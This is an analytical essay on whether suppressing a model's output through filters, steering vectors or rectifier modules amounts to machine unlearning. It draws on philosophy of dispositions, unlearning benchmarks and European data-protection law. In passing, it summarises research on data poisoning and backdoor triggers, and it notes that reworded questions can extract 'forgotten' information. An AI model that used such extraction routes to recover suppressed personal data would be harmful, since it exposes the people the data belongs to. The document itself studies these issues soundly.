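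The disposition test is about what a model would do in circumstances that may never arise. Philosophers have long argued about properties like this. Their standard example is fragility, which a glass can have without ever breaking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with the simplest definition: an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. Johnston (1992) and Bird (1998) raised a counterexample. A fragile glass packed in foam doesn't break when struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever. Johnston called the packing a masker, and Bird called such things antidotes.

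Martin (1994) described a different counterexample, the fink, which adds or removes the disposition itself at the moment of testing. For example, a live electrical wire could be attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch it and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live until then, but touching it never produces a current.

The developer who added the filter has built a mask. The model still writes "14 Elm Street", and the filter stops the text before it reaches the user. A fink would be software that swaps in the retrained model's weights whenever a question mentions the person's name, then swaps the old weights back. Someone asking either service for the address would see only refusals, so a test from outside can't show that the old disposition is gone.

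The philosopher David Lewis proposed a definition in 1997 that deals with finks. Under a simplified version, an object has a disposition if some internal property, together with the test, would cause the result, provided the object kept that property for long enough. For a language model, the obvious internal property is the weights. If the old weights stayed in place when the question was asked, the model would give the address, so the swapping service's original model still has the disposition. The definition works less well for masks, because the packed glass keeps its internal structure and still doesn't break.

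Others defend the simple definition. Choi and Gundersen argue that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, though it is still disposed to break when struck without its packing, which is a different disposition. By the same reasoning, the filtering developer could truthfully say that its model is no longer disposed to reveal the address when asked, as long as it also admitted that the model is still disposed to reveal it when asked without the filter.

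The usual reply is to imagine an exact duplicate of the glass with no packing. The duplicate is fragile, and it is hard to believe that two physically identical glasses differ in fragility because one is in a box. The running example also contains duplicates, since the filtering and steering developers hold identical files. If dispositions are internal to the object, the two models have the same dispositions, and so does a third copy running without a wrapper.

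But some dispositions depend partly on a thing's surroundings. McKitrick's examples, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include vulnerability and visibility. A town becomes less vulnerable when someone builds a wall around it, even if nothing inside the town changes. The safety of the person who complained is more like this, because an output filter makes their address harder to get from the service without altering the model's tendency to write it.

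### When the foam is part of the glass

Suppose the steering developer adds its refusal vector to the model's bias and publishes the model file. The wrapper used to be separate, so anyone could ask what the model would do without it. Now it is a few thousand of the billions of numbers in that file. Whether the model still has its old disposition depends on whether a mask can be intrinsic, meaning part of the object whose disposition it masks.

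Choi thinks an object can't have a disposition that one of its own built-in properties would stop it from showing. He imagines an object with the same microstructure as a fragile glass, plus a built-in property that would make it lose that microstructure if anyone struck it. He thinks this object isn't fragile. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, agrees that dispositions are not open to intrinsic finks or antidotes. If they are right, folding the vector into the model removes the disposition, even though the model computes the same activations as it did with the wrapper outside.

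Clarke and Fara, among others, accept intrinsic interference. Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who believes in finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones. One example used to support this view is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it whole without harm, but peeling it doesn't make it poisonous, because it already was. On this view, the folded model is still disposed to give out the address, and the refusal vector masks that disposition as the skin masks the berry's poison.

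The berry example is persuasive because everyone can see where the skin ends. Choi (2017) presses this point in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, where he examines Kittle's attempt to separate the dispositions that are open to intrinsic interference from those that aren't, and concludes that no such distinction is in sight.

The problem is worse for language models than for berries, because weights are numbers and anyone can subtract one set from another. If subtracting the refusal vector counts as peeling the skin, then subtracting the difference between the retrained and original weights might count too. That would restore the original weights, and the address with them. The retrained model would then also have a masked disposition to recite the address, which is absurd.

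One way to draw the line is to check whether what we subtract contains the missing information. If the model gives the address once a general refusal vector is subtracted, the address must have been in the rest of the file, because it wasn't in the vector. But if we undo retraining by subtracting the list of differences it made, the address has to come from that list, because the retrained weights never learned it. By this standard, the folded refusal vector is a mask, and retraining is a real change of disposition.

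The folded projection is harder to classify. Nobody can undo it from the file alone, so it looks like a permanent change. But the deleted direction may have been related to the model's willingness to answer rather than to the address, so the address could still be in the weights.

### What it takes to have a capability

The philosophical debate does not settle how to test a real model for a disposition. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a procedure. On their account, a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the rule for picking the next token.

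They use "trying" in a thin sense that implies no intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the task is the best explanation of the output. To check this, they suggest testing whether the output changes when something that matters to the task changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to say 57 whatever the question would fail the check.

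If the model produces "14 Elm Street" because the user typed it earlier in the conversation, it has only repeated the address. If it gives that address for this person however the question is worded, and gives something else for other names, that is much better evidence that it has learned the address. The evaluator should try many questions under several sets of conditions. Reliable success under one set shows that the model has the capability, but showing that it lacks the capability requires ruling out success under every set.

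Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and count filters among the background conditions. They consider a filter that blocks every harmful output. The system made up of the model and the filter lacks the harmful capability, but the model still has it in general and just can't exercise it in that deployment. They call such a capability "masked", a term borrowed from philosophy.

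Filters are easier to classify than steering vectors. Harding and Sharadin treat specifying a model's parameters and architecture as equivalent to specifying the function it computes. This causes no problem for an ordinary model, but a steering vector changes the function from tokens to scores while leaving the parameters the same. Their account therefore doesn't settle whether a steered model is the old model under new conditions or a new model.

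Harding and Sharadin also suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations can reasonably count as part of the model. A steering vector that the developer never switches off might qualify. But whether it is fixed depends on who is evaluating. A customer who can only send text can't remove it, while the provider's engineers can easily set α to zero. Harding and Sharadin accept that the model's boundary is largely a matter of convention.

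Folding the vector into the bias exposes a weakness in the disposition test. While the vector is outside the file, an evaluator can treat switching it off as a change in background conditions, and the model turns out to have the capability. Once the vector is in the bias, removing it means changing the parameters, which on this account produces a different model. The evaluator can then vary only things like prompts and sampling, and if none of them brings out the address, the folded model lacks the capability. Two versions that behave identically then get different results because of where the vector is stored. This is the best objection to the test, which gives a clear answer only if everyone agrees on what counts as the wrapper.

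Harding and Sharadin discuss a related difficulty with safety training, which they think usually leaves a model's capabilities in place and makes it less likely to try harmful things. If no prompt could get the trained model to try, people would want to say the capability was gone, even though the model might still succeed if it did try. To address this, they suggest requiring that the attempt be practically available, meaning that the model gives it a meaningful probability. They add that if a small amount of further training brings out a capability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. An evaluator could use this method on the folded model too, without first finding the vector.

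### The case for judging only the deployed system

A more practical person might argue that only the deployed system's behavior is worth testing. Someone whose address leaks is harmed when the address reaches another person, and a file that never produces it for anyone does not harm them in that way. On this view, the four developers have done equally well for as long as their services keep refusing.

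The view is convenient, but there are also arguments for it. A language model always needs other software to turn the prompt into tokens and pick a token from the scores, so even "the model without its wrapper" is a system that somebody has assembled. Choi and Gundersen's defense of the simple definition also supports the view, because it ties the disposition to the conditions the object is actually in. Harding and Sharadin also say that people often care most about what a model can do where it will be used.

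Systems change more easily than models do. If the steering developer sets α to zero by mistake during an update, the address reappears in the next reply. The retraining developer has no equivalent setting. A test of today's behavior gives the same result for both services, so it misses a difference that the person who complained would surely want to know about.

Outputs can also be a poor guide to the information a model contains. Before changing a Llama model, Li and colleagues compared the truthfulness of its answers with the accuracy of simple classifiers that read its activations. They found a 40% gap in favor of the classifiers, so the activations contained a lot of information that didn't appear in the answers.

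A defender of the behavior test can reply that the tester should have named a larger system, one that includes the same model after a faulty update, behind another interface, or on a stranger's computer. That reply is fair, but it removes most of the disagreement, because a behavior test that covers every system in which the weights might run is very close to a disposition test. Likewise, limiting a disposition test to one company's current setup makes it a behavior test. The remaining dispute is whether to include only the conditions the provider has set up or also those that someone with a copy of the weights could create.

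## Removing information compared with suppressing it

The weight, behavior and disposition tests compare a model with an earlier version of itself, but researchers who study deletion compare it with a model that never saw the data. They use "removal" to mean ending the influence of chosen training data on the weights. Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in the output, even if the weights still encode it.

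### The retrained reference

The yardstick for removal is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Training involves chance, because the software starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The standard therefore compares the models that each procedure might produce, and how likely each one is. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, write it as

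Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

- D is the full training data, F is the forget set, and R is what remains of D without F.
- Θ_R is the retrained reference, trained on R alone. Θ′ is the model that comes out of the deletion procedure.
- L(·) is the probability distribution over the models a procedure might produce.
- Dist is a chosen measure of the distance between two distributions.
- τ is the tolerance, the largest distance that still counts as removal. If the two distributions are identical, researchers call the result exact unlearning.

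The condition must hold for every D and every F, so it is a property of the procedure, and nobody can establish it by inspecting a single weights file.

One common way to measure closeness comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a result. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ′ is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ_R is in S] + δ

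and the same must hold with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. Let S be the models that answer "14 Elm Street" when someone asks for the address, and suppose 1% of retrained models do so by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most about 1.2% of the models from the deletion procedure may do so. Now suppose the developer leaves the weights alone, and 99% of models trained on the address recite it. With δ at zero, ε would have to be about 4.6, which allows a 99-fold difference and promises very little.

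Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to be measured between weights or between behaviors, meaning the outputs for some range of prompts under some rule for picking tokens. The two versions give different results for the four developers.

The retraining developer meets both the weights and behavior standards exactly, provided it found every copy of the address. The filtering developer fails on weights, because its weights still come from training on D. It probably fails on behavior too, because the filter returns a fixed message, while a model that never saw the address would most likely invent one or say it doesn't know. The steering developer has the same two problems. Its model refuses questions about this person more often than questions about anyone else, which a retrained model probably wouldn't do. The rectifying developer also fails on weights, but it might come close on behavior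 if it trained its module to imitate a model that never saw the address.

There is some evidence that a wrapper can meet one behavioral version of the standard without changing the weights. On TOFU's 1% task, the gated rotation built by Turani and colleagues passed a test comparing it with a model that never saw the forgotten authors. A control that only instructed the model to refuse failed the test, with a p-value of 0.003 for the smallest model.

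Turani and colleagues also tested the same method with five membership inference attacks, scored so that 1 means perfect detection of training examples and 0.5 means guessing. Before the intervention, the attacks scored close to 1. With it, four of them dropped to about 0.25, worse than guessing, because the rotation made the forgotten material look less familiar than text the model had never seen. An attacker who reversed their answers would therefore score about 0.75.

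The results were similar on MUSE, a benchmark of real news articles and books. The retrained reference scored 33.1 on questions about the deleted news articles, presumably because it could work out or guess part of the answers. The model with the rotation scored 0.7. Under the removal standard, the target is 33.1, so 0.7 is too low, although it would be the better score if forgetting meant not answering.

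### Two goals and the gaps between them

Bogen and colleagues explain how removal and suppression came to share the name "machine unlearning". Early research aimed at removal. It dealt mainly with models that choose from a short list of outputs, such as "cat" or "dog", and much of it responded to the European right to be forgotten. Generative models can produce almost anything, so researchers also began looking for ways to control their outputs.

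Some methods for controlling outputs change the weights, through further training or direct edits. Others change only the system around the model, and the unchanged weights file is then strong evidence that the information has not been removed. A changed file is weak evidence of removal, because a developer who trains a model to refuse questions about the address produces a new weights file but only suppresses the address.

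Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. The most important for wrappers is that suppressing information is not a substitute for removing it. The suppressed information may still be in the weights, where it can surface or affect other answers. This matters wherever a law requires the data itself to be removed.

Removing information also doesn't guarantee that it won't appear in a model's outputs. One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a work under stated conditions. The training data included no unlicensed copies of Disney's copyrighted images, but it did include people's own photographs, some apparently from Disney World. When given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a picture that resembles the character.

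CommonCanvas is a good test case because the unlicensed images were never in its training data, so a failed deletion can't explain what it produces. One could argue that the holiday photographs showing Mickey Mouse should have been left out too, but then it is hard to know where to stop. To remove every trace of Spider-Man, a developer would have to decide whether to exclude children in Halloween costumes, comic books in general, and perhaps anything red and blue. Personal data raises the same difficulty, because a person who asks a company to delete their pictures may also appear in the background of other people's family photographs.

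The remaining mismatches are about what happens after training:

- A model is not the same as its outputs. A user can put information about someone into the prompt, and the model can combine it with what it learned from similar people to infer, say, that person's health status. It can do this even if retraining removed everything about them.
- An output is not the same as its use. A harmless answer about one chemical reaction may be the missing piece for someone who already has the rest of a dangerous recipe.
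- Both removal and suppression can have side effects on material that nobody meant to touch.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Some recent methods are called unlearning even though they remove nothing from the model. *CURaTE* (2026) describes a filter that stores an embedding of each deletion request and compares later prompts with the stored list. The paper states that this storage step "constitutes the entirety of our unlearning process" once the system is running.

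*InstantForget* (2026) deals with backdoors, hidden triggers that make an image classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. When an image's activations look abnormal, the software blends them with the average for normal images. The paper calls this unlearning and describes the edit as "trivially reversible", because it leaves the weights untouched.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for procedures that aim to match the retrained reference. Their argument has roughly five steps:

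1. Deletion in the original sense concerns a definite set of training examples, so it has a definite yardstick, which is the model retrained without them.
2. Many papers on language models pursue goals that depend on a policy instead. If a model must "forget" how to make bombs, someone has to decide whether it may still explain the relevant chemistry. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital? The training data can't settle either question.
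3. A model can satisfy a policy without resembling the retrained reference. A model that refuses everything has almost no overlap with the correct answers, while a retrained model would often get them partly right.
4. Training data can also affect a model in ways that questions about the data won't reveal.
5. When one word covers both goals, researchers can promise deletion and then measure only whether the model stays silent. Readers can't tell which guarantee they are getting.

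The fourth step rests on a hypothetical case. A developer uses another company's model without permission to generate worked mathematical solutions, then trains its own model on them. The developer's model gets better at mathematics in general, and the other company demands that the developer make it unlearn the solutions. Suppose the model now solves 60 out of 100 new problems, and a model trained without the solutions would solve 40. A filter that blocks every copied solution leaves the score at 60, because the new problems are not in the forget set. Removing what the model learned from the solutions would lower the score to 40.

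Yoon and colleagues accept that a developer who keeps the improvement can't also claim to have removed the data. If a model retrained without the data would still have solved 60 problems, removal should not reduce that skill.

They have no experiment on mathematical skill, but they cite related work by Pawelczyk and colleagues on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to cause unwanted behavior. The forget set consisted entirely of the planted examples, so there was no doubt about what to delete, but existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior.

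The first four steps seem logically sound to me, though the fourth is weaker for a home address, because a model probably learns very little from it beyond the address itself.

The fifth supports clearer labels more than it supports any particular label. Yoon and colleagues concede this by calling it a reasonable compromise to speak of "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", as long as each term has its own guarantee and its own evidence.

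In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define "unlearning" in almost the opposite way. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of specific examples, which covers most requests to delete personal data. They use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior when the developer has only some examples of it. The result is then compared with a model trained without any example of the concept, including those the developer never found. A company that reports it has "unlearned" something could therefore mean opposite things under the two proposals. Both proposals still compare the result with retraining, and blocking answers isn't enough under either.

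Triantafillou and colleagues also show that untraining sometimes requires no change to the model. They use a memorization score, which is the probability that a model gives the right answer when a given example was in its training data, minus the probability when it wasn't. Suppose the model gives the address 90% of the time after training on a certain web page, and 88% of the time without that page, because other pages list the address too. The score is 0.02. If the request covers only that page, the unchanged model already comes close to the standard, even though it still gives the address 90% of the time.

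### Where a rectifier falls

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, define unlearning differently, limiting it to techniques that modify a model's parameters. They include retraining, further training, and "adding/removing some parameters". They exclude guardrails (filters and protective prompts) and other kinds of output suppression.

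This excludes the filtering developer but may include the rectifying developer. A module like GRUN adds the parameters of its trained gate and correction to the model's calculation and leaves the old ones in place. A corrector that rewrites finished drafts is harder to classify, because its parameters arguably belong to a second model. The steering developer's vector would count if the developer saved it in the model's bias, and probably wouldn't if the software added it at run time, although the activations are the same in both cases.

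A technique can satisfy Marino and colleagues' parameter rule without achieving removal. They also give a formal definition, with the same ε and δ as above, that treats a model and its parameters as the same thing. A rectified model fails that definition because its original weights are still the product of training on the address, and it has an extra module that no retrained model would have. The parameter rule is best read as a criterion for which techniques belong to the field, and the formal definition as a criterion for which of those techniques succeed.

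The looser rule makes more sense because the paper is about the European Union's AI Act, not the right to be forgotten. It points out that a developer who removes mislabeled examples to make a model more accurate shouldn't need a privacy guarantee. A rectifier could serve that purpose well, but it is a poor fit for a person who wants their data removed.

### When there is no forget set to remove

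The retraining standard assumes that somebody can list the examples to delete. That is difficult but conceivable for an address, and may be impossible for knowledge spread over many documents. Bogen and colleagues observe that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high school chemistry course. No single lesson is dangerous by itself, and deleting them all would also remove ordinary knowledge of chemistry.

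Triantafillou and colleagues admit that a developer often can't specify every example of a behavior. They also exclude very general abilities from their definition, such as edge detection (finding outlines in a picture), which a model could learn from almost any images. Without a natural set of data to leave out, there is no retrained reference to compare with.

A model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from others it still knows. *critique of machine unlearning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if facts A and B together imply C, deleting C achieves little when the model knows A and B and can reason. The developer would also have to delete A or B, or damage the model's ability to reason. The essay considers deletion more promising for rare facts with few connections to anything else. A private person's house number is a very isolated fact, but a model can still work it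 out if it knows that the person lives in the only yellow house on Elm Street and that the yellow house is number 14.

For this kind of knowledge, control of outputs may be the only goal a developer can state. People can test and argue about the claim that a service will not give instructions for making nerve agents. But the claim that a model has the weights it would have had without the relevant data has no clear meaning until someone says which data are relevant. Yoon and colleagues don't dispute the value of controlling outputs, and ask only that developers not call it unlearning.

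Bogen and colleagues note that deciding what to suppress is open-ended, just as deciding what to remove is. A filter for dangerous chemistry, for example, needs a rule about which chemistry is dangerous. But a developer can write a suppression rule, see where it goes wrong and revise it the same day, whereas fixing a gap in the forget set requires training the model again.

### How a keyword search did well on unlearning tests

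In early 2024, most researchers working on language models treated unlearning as changing a model's weights. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried much simpler methods on three of the field's benchmarks in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*.

On TOFU, a keyword search checked each reply from a Llama 2 model for the names of the forgotten authors and withheld any reply that contained one. It blocked 100% of the answers about forgotten authors on the 1% task, 94% on the 5% task and 92% on the 10% task, and let through every correct answer about the other authors. Language models were also tested as filters. GPT-4 worked well, but a small model did not always. An untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden answers on the 5% task, but only 9.9% of the permitted questions still got a correct answer.

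The second benchmark uses 300 questions about the Harry Potter books to score how familiar a model seems with them. Thaker and colleagues added an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the books. This halved the score of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, though 20 steps of further training lowered it more. The instruction also cut accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense from 57.7% to 18.9%, while a version trained for 120 steps to forget the books scored 55.7%.

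Results on the third benchmark, WMDP, were mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent. A good result is low accuracy on the hazardous subjects and high accuracy on general knowledge. SSD and RMU are methods that edit the weights.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | Hazardous chemistry | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
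| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

The filter roughly matched SSD on the hazardous questions and did far less harm to general knowledge. RMU was clearly better than the filter on biology and cybersecurity, but had no effect on chemistry. Overall, the filter rivalled the two methods but did not beat them.

Thaker and colleagues acknowledged that their filters don't meet formal definitions of unlearning and would fail TOFU's comparison with a retrained model. They argued that filters should still be taken seriously because people who use a model through an API see only its outputs. They also assumed that users ask ordinary questions and don't try to trick the system.

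A keyword search can't remove anything from a model's weights, so if it scores high on a test, a high score on that test isn't evidence of removal for any method. The weight-editing methods may still have removed information, but the scores can't be used to determine whether they did. The search did so well on TOFU because nearly every question is about exactly one author and includes the author's name, which real requests for information often don't do.

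TOFU's more careful measure divides the probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a correct one. Most of the correct answers contain the author's name, so the filter reduces their probability to zero, which makes the ratio undefined.

The weaknesses mattered because so much research relied on a few benchmarks. A follow-up, *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from that year. Of these, 82% used one set of questions the model should fail and another it should still answer, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Small, innocent changes to the questions were enough to bring out supposedly forgotten information or spoil answers the model should have kept. Where the goal was to forget a general concept, some benchmarks supplied no data to forget, so the test questions defined the target.

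Guardrails have since become a standard comparison. In 2026, Pan and Wang tested their own filter against two of them. Yoon and colleagues find that the benchmarks still measure different things. TOFU and MUSE include a retrained reference model, but several later papers use TOFU without it, and two of MUSE's measures just give higher scores for less overlap with the original text. WMDP has no retrained reference model and measures whether a capability has been suppressed.

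They recommend that anyone who claims removal name a reference model and report how much the altered model differs from it, including on new tasks that the deleted data might have helped with. Where full retraining is too expensive, they accept a stand-in, such as a smaller retraining study or the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data. If the address entered late in training and the developer kept an earlier copy, that comparison would cost very little.

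## Whether suppression satisfies data deletion laws

A developer can comply with the law without matching the retrained reference, because legislators and regulators set their own standards for deletion. The main one in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. A home address next to a name clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the weights that lead a chatbot to recite the address do. If they don't, the model contains no personal data for the company to delete.

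### Does a model contain personal data?

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models don't store personal data. It reasoned that training splits documents into tokens and produces weights that record how tokens relate to one another, and that neither the token "Elm" nor any single weight identifies anybody. The Danish authority took the same position, according to *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant*, part of a series from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On this view, people have GDPR rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and a company may lawfully use a model even if it broke the law in training it.

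If Hamburg is right, the developer that filtered has met every legal obligation it could have regarding the model, so the developer that retrained did not need to pay for a new one.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position five months later in its Opinion 28/2024. Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance* reports that the Board wants a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessor has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

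The model in the running example fails this test because it gives the address in answer to an ordinary question. The Board's approach, which looks at what people can get out of the weights, is more convincing than Hamburg's, which looked at what the weights are made of. By Hamburg's reasoning, a compressed file wouldn't contain the address either, since no part of it reads "14 Elm Street". The comparison with a compressed file holds for text that a model recites reliably, but not for much of what chatbots write about people, which is a guess rather than an exact copy.

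France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applies the Board's test and concludes in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures.

If a filter stops every query from producing the address, a company could argue that nobody is likely to obtain it by querying the model. CNIL lists robust filters in the system around a model among the ways to prevent the processing of personal data. But the company's engineers can still run the model without the filter. A filter may therefore help to show that the deployed system doesn't process the address, without making the model anonymous.

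### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. The person in the running example would probably rely on the right to object. Companies that collect training data from the web usually claim a "legitimate interest" in doing so, which lets people object for reasons related to their own situation. The company then has to erase the data unless it has overriding grounds to keep it. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

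The GDPR doesn't define "erasure", but other parts of it suggest that hiding data is not enough. Storing personal data already counts as processing it, so a company whose weights contain a person's address is still processing the address even if no user sees it. Article 18 gives people a separate right to the "restriction" of processing, under which a company keeps the data but stops using it for most purposes. The GDPR would hardly need both rights if restriction were the same as erasure, and a filter looks more like restriction.

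This textual argument is strong for an ordinary database, where erasing an entry costs almost nothing. But erasing data from a model can mean retraining it from scratch, and regulators have had to decide what to do when a company refuses to pay for that.

### The French route from retraining to filters

The 2024 draft of CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* offered retraining as the only remedy for data in a model. The final version, from January 2026, adds filters as a remedy and describes a procedure that starts with finding the person.

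A company often can't tell whether its model has learned anything about a particular individual. The CNIL suggests that it ask the complainant for prompts that bring out the data, and also run its own prepared queries. The company should check that the reply isn't a plausible guess and that the data didn't come from a web search or a connected database. If the data did come from one of these, the request concerns that component and whoever added it.

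Next, the company weighs the risk to the person against the cost of a remedy. In one CNIL example, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly informs users about the work of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim when users ask certain questions, and the company must in principle offer a solution. The running example is much closer to the insurance case, because disclosing a private home address has little public value and can put someone in danger.

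The CNIL considers retraining the most effective solution. A company normally has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex, so it can handle several requests in one training run. If the next run is later than that, the company can use a filter in the meantime. If retraining would be disproportionate, a filter alone can be enough, provided the company demonstrates that it is effective and robust. The CNIL calls a filter robust if people cannot circumvent it.

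Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost everything. An exact search misses rewordings, and both GUARD-IT's gate and Pan and Wang's filter let some forbidden questions through. The CNIL presumably tolerates some leaks, but it doesn't say how many, so a company and a regulator could get the same test results for a filter and disagree about whether it passes.

The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the CNIL's recommendation as a way to comply with people's rights without retraining. This is correct but incomplete, because the CNIL also writes that filters address a model's effects "without deleting data from the model itself". A company that relies on a filter hasn't erased the address, but has argued that erasure would be disproportionate and offered the filter instead. The CNIL wants companies to tell people how they have handled a request, particularly when a change to the training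 data hasn't reached the model. So the developer using a filter should not write "We have deleted your address", even if the regulator accepts the filter.

That acceptance may also be temporary. The CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, companies will have to grant some requests they can refuse today.

### Filters for sensitive data

In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which cover the collection of training data from websites. It invited comments until 30 October. In the draft, the EDPB concedes that companies cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology.

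The Board discusses output filters mainly in connection with "special categories" of data, such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits processing these unless an exception applies, yet anyone who scrapes a large part of the web will collect some of them. The Board suggests that the prohibition may apply less strictly to data collected by accident, if the company takes precautions at every stage:

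- Before collection, it sets precise criteria and excludes websites likely to contain such data.
- After collection, it deletes any sensitive data it finds in the dataset, including when someone plausibly points it out.
- During development, it tests the model against attempts to extract the data and adds output filters.
- Once the system is in use, it monitors the outputs constantly, and if sensitive data appears it immediately strengthens the filters or restricts certain prompts.

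The Board wants companies to consider unlearning in the longer term, and says that algorithms able to guarantee deletion from a model may one day replace both output filters and retraining. So for now, the Board treats filtering as an acceptable way to control sensitive data that a company couldn't avoid collecting. It doesn't explain how a company should answer an Article 17 request about a trained model, and a home address is not in a special category, so the developer who uses a filter can cite the guidelines only by analogy.

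Safeguards on outputs also matter earlier, when a company has to show that its interest in scraping outweighs the interests of the people affected. The Board gives the example of a text generator trained only on freely accessible material that people have clearly made public. Its developer limits memorization and restricts problematic outputs, among other safeguards. The Board considers that this developer's interest would generally prevail.

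*Regulating the irreversible* (2026), an article on Privacy World, a blog run by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects to this use of filters. Safeguards are supposed to weigh in a company's favor because they reduce the interference with people's rights. The article argues that filters don't reduce it, because the data stays in the weights and the filter only keeps it out of the output. On this view, regulators who give credit for filters reward a company's effort instead of measuring the effect on people.

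The objection is partly right, because keeping the address in the weights is an interference and a filter does not remove the address. But disclosing it is also an interference, and a worse one for the person who complained. The EDPB asks how likely further harm is once a company's safeguards are in place, and a working filter makes it less likely that a stranger will turn up at 14 Elm Street. It is fairer to say that a filter reduces one part of the interference, by an amount that depends on how well it works.

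Privacy World's broader argument, which is harder to answer, is that a company cannot know everything it has scraped or undo what its model has learned, so it can only document its precautions. The article concludes that the Board has in effect set a standard of diligence and should call it one, because the label determines what a claimant has to prove. The claimant would have to show that the company was careless, whereas under a standard of erasure it would be enough to show that the address was still there.

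Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews the DPC's work on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and reports improvements in areas including transparency, data minimization and the protection of children. The report has a chapter on the right to object but none on erasure, so developers will find more detailed guidance on filters in the French and EU documents.

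### The search engine precedent

The best precedent for treating suppression as erasure comes from search engines. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask Google to remove links from the results of searches for their name. The linked page stays online, and Google can still show it in the results of other searches. In technical terms this is suppression, but the EU Court of Justice treats it as part of the right to erasure.

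In *GC and Others*, decided in September 2019, the Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine that links to pages containing such data, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB explains that the search engine doesn't have to check every page in advance. Its duty arises from listing a page in the results for someone's name, and it checks the page when that person asks. The EDPB bases its lenient approach to accidentally scraped data on this ruling, but insists that the ruling is not a general exemption and that a company must show its processing is relevantly similar to a search engine's.

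On the same day, the Court held in a second case between Google and the CNIL that EU law doesn't require Google to remove a link from every version of its search engine worldwide. Within the EU, though, Google has to effectively prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people from reaching the link by searching for the name. This standard is much easier to meet than the CNIL's demand for filters that nobody can circumvent, so a filter that stopped most people but not a determined one might meet the Court's standard and fail the CNIL's.

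A developer that filters a person's address out of a model's output could argue that it has done what Google does when it removes the address from search results. Privacy World argues that the analogy fails because a search engine can remove a result for one individual on request, and anyone can check that it has, whereas a company can't remove one individual's data from a trained model.

This reply makes the wrong comparison. Removing a link leaves the page in place, so the equivalent for a model is filtering its output, which a company can do for one individual. Other differences weaken the analogy more. It is easy to check whether a link still appears in a list of results, but a model can express the same address in many different ways. A search engine also points to a page that somebody else published and remains responsible for, whereas the developer copied the address into its own training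 data. If the model outputs the address from its weights, there may be no other publisher for the person to pursue. Finally, some developers publish their models' weights, while Google doesn't hand out copies of its search index.

The precedent therefore shows that suppression can count as erasure under European law. It is most useful to a company that keeps its weights private and can reliably identify what it has to suppress.

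### Putting data "beyond use"

British regulators have developed another alternative to deletion. In 2014 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance for organizations that could not fully delete electronic records. It was prepared to treat data as "beyond use" if the organization met four conditions:

- It cannot, or will not try to, use the data to make decisions about the person or to affect them in any way.
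- It gives no other organization access to the data.
- It protects the data with appropriate security.
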